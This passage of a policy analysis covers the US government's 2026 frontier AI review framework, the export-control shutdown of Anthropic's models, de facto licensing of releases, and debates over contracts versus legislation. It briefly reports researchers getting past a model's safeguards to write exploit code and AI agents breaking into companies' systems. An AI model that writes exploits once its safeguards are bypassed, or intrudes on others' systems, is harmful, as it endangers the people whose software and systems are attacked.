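Tillipman expects agencies to use the framework because few of them can judge a frontier model's hacking ability themselves, and no official wants to be blamed for choosing the model behind a major breach. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, agreed in March to use the Commerce Department center's help in evaluating models for USAi, its platform for testing AI tools. The "covered" label marks a model as risky, but Tillipman argues that going through the process will still work as a credential, since a contracting officer can record that the lab took part. The order also directs the government's cybersecurity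 agency to help states, hospitals and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, which gives labs another market to compete for.

Tillipman made this prediction in June, before officials had finished the framework, and gave no example of a solicitation that already rewarded participation. Even if agencies made participation a firm condition, a lab could meet it with weak protection for its model weights, because the government would be testing the model's abilities rather than the lab's defenses.

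### The export-control order against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the disclaimer, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a release without buying anything. On June 12 it told Anthropic that the company needed an export license to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own employees. Anthropic had about an hour and a half to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

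Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Sacks said this amounted to "the operability of a cyber weapon", according to Lawfare. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after officials begged the company for hours to work with them.

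The department withdrew the controls nearly three weeks later, once Anthropic had agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release, quickly share information about new ways around its safeguards, provide computing power for joint research, and work toward an industry-wide security standard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

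These commitments resemble contract terms in that they were negotiated with one company and backed by a penalty, but the government bought nothing. They also applied to a lab that the Pentagon had already excluded, and that no security clause in a Pentagon purchase could have reached. But they mostly covered testing models and preventing misuse. Spencer Fane does not mention protecting model weights in its account of them, although stolen weights would let foreign users run the model without any safeguards.

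Lutnick gave no criteria for reimposing the controls and set no standard for other labs. Businesses that relied on the two models were not warned or consulted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials used export law for something it was not designed for and acted after the release without an agreed threshold. This criticism of the process is fair, even if officials were right to worry about this model.

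### Licensing in practice

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two weeks after the shutdown, but only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman told users the limit was "bad news" and that the government had asked for it. On July 8, according to Axios, the administration approved a broad launch.

In August, the Center for American Progress published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, in which Adam Conner, who works on technology policy, considers these events together. He argues that officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, though no single step amounts to a license. He thinks the treatment of Anthropic threatens every other lab. The center often opposes the administration, but Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another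 administration might have done the same.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked how this system works. Outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who can read it, or whether a participating lab may share its models with other governments.

"Licensing" reasonably describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but it is less clear that the practice is settled. A real licensing law would tell a company how to apply, how long the decision takes and how to appeal. OpenAI had none of this, and the government's power over it rested on the company's fear of being treated like Anthropic. A lab with more money and a friend in the White House might doubt the threat and refuse to comply. Conner wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the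 decision.

### What the August deadline produced

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Spencer Fane wrote at the end of the month that the deadline had passed without a publicly confirmed framework. The government later listed a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, so officials seem to have finished on time.

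The public still could not read the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal agencies on September 1 to make them disclose its text, the list of trusted partners and the legal authority behind it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says officials set up the process without any legal authority. That probably goes too far, since an agency doesn't need a new law to test a model that a company offers it, but officials have not said which powers they are relying on. In a letter of October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

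Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from leaks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined state-of-the-art abilities or national security risk. Officials want to review models that are nearly ready for launch, and several agencies share the review. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models.

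One reported security term requires that, during the review, the model stay in a high-security environment, officials log access in detail, and employees have limited access. Nolan reads the limit on employees as applying to the lab's own staff. If so, it is stricter than anything American AI laws and bills would require, but it lasts no more than 30 days. A spy inside the lab could copy the weights before or after the review.

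In the autumn the administration added another voluntary measure, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the United States will stick with self-regulation for the major developers. On December 3 the companies and the chairs of Trump's AI task force set the first deadlines, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is still nonbinding, so a lab would not break the law by missing a deadline.

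### The argument that contracts prepare the way

A legislature can't require strong security unless it knows what to require and someone can check compliance. Supporters of the stopgap view argue that contracts and voluntary programs can supply both. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order, despite its disclaimer, builds "the scaffolding" a mandatory system would need, because it creates a government test for when a model becomes dangerous. The America First Policy Institute's much more pro-administration *Expert Insights* also expects the framework to increase what the government knows about AI capabilities.

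The benefit could be greater for security than for testing. Nobody outside the labs knows what it would cost to protect a training cluster against state hackers, or how much it would slow research. If the Pentagon wrote such a requirement into one agreement and inspected the lab every few months, officials would soon have figures for both. Congress could then set a deadline for every lab without relying on the industry's estimates.

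Contracts can also create a supply of assessors, which CMMC lacked. The audits that labs have promised this month could give auditors some practice before a law such as the FRONTIER Act requires audits, and would make it harder for labs to argue that outside review is impossible. But the auditors would mostly learn about safety tests and internal controls, and might never test a lab's security by trying to steal a model.

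The argument that contract rules are a useful stopgap assumes that lawmakers can learn from them. FedRAMP's controls were public, so Congress could see what it was writing into law. But the June order's benchmark is classified, and the administration won't release a seven-page description of the framework. Committees with security clearances could ask for both, but most members and nearly all independent experts could not check whether the standard was any good. Tillipman proposes that the Commerce Department center publish a common method and approve outside assessors, which would give Congress a model for legislation.

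### The argument that contracts get in the way

The opposing argument is that contract rules can reduce the demand for legislation. Roosevelt's 1941 order led organizers to call off a planned march, and an official AI program could similarly ease pressure by letting lawmakers say that the government is dealing with the problem. The September accord came after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and the administration treated the accord as a reason to continue with self-regulation.

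Some members of Congress still pursued oversight of AI. On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask what standards and legal powers it was using to restrict models. The text of the FRONTIER Act had appeared less than two weeks earlier, and Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, cited the framework's secrecy as a reason to pass it, saying that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". An unpopular arrangement can therefore increase demand for a law. But no general AI bill had passed by early December, and nobody can say whether one would have passed without the framework.

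Contract rules and private programs may also benefit the companies already taking part. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a left-right coalition wants the White House to publish the framework's text. If agencies began to favor labs that had gone through the process, the established labs would have good reason to oppose a public law that let everyone qualify on the same terms.

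The framework's exclusion of open-weight models complicates this. Nolan notes that it could help smaller companies catch up, because they would face fewer checks, or hurt them, because customers might prefer a model with the government's apparent approval. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a few dominant closed labs more than Chinese competition, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it designed the framework to protect those labs. Either way, the exclusion does not improve security, since an open-weight developer can still have an unreleased model worth stealing.

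A contract standard can also become permanent before anyone has debated it. FedRAMP and CMMC both moved from policy to requirement, but their controls were public, so companies and researchers could argue about them. Tillipman worries that the frontier framework will go through the same process with a classified threshold. Once agencies, contractors and insurers rely on the NSA's label, changing the test will disrupt all of them, and Congress may find it easier to endorse the existing system than to ask whether it measures the right thing. Such a law would make a model's hacking ability the trigger for oversight and leave the labs' own security as it is now.
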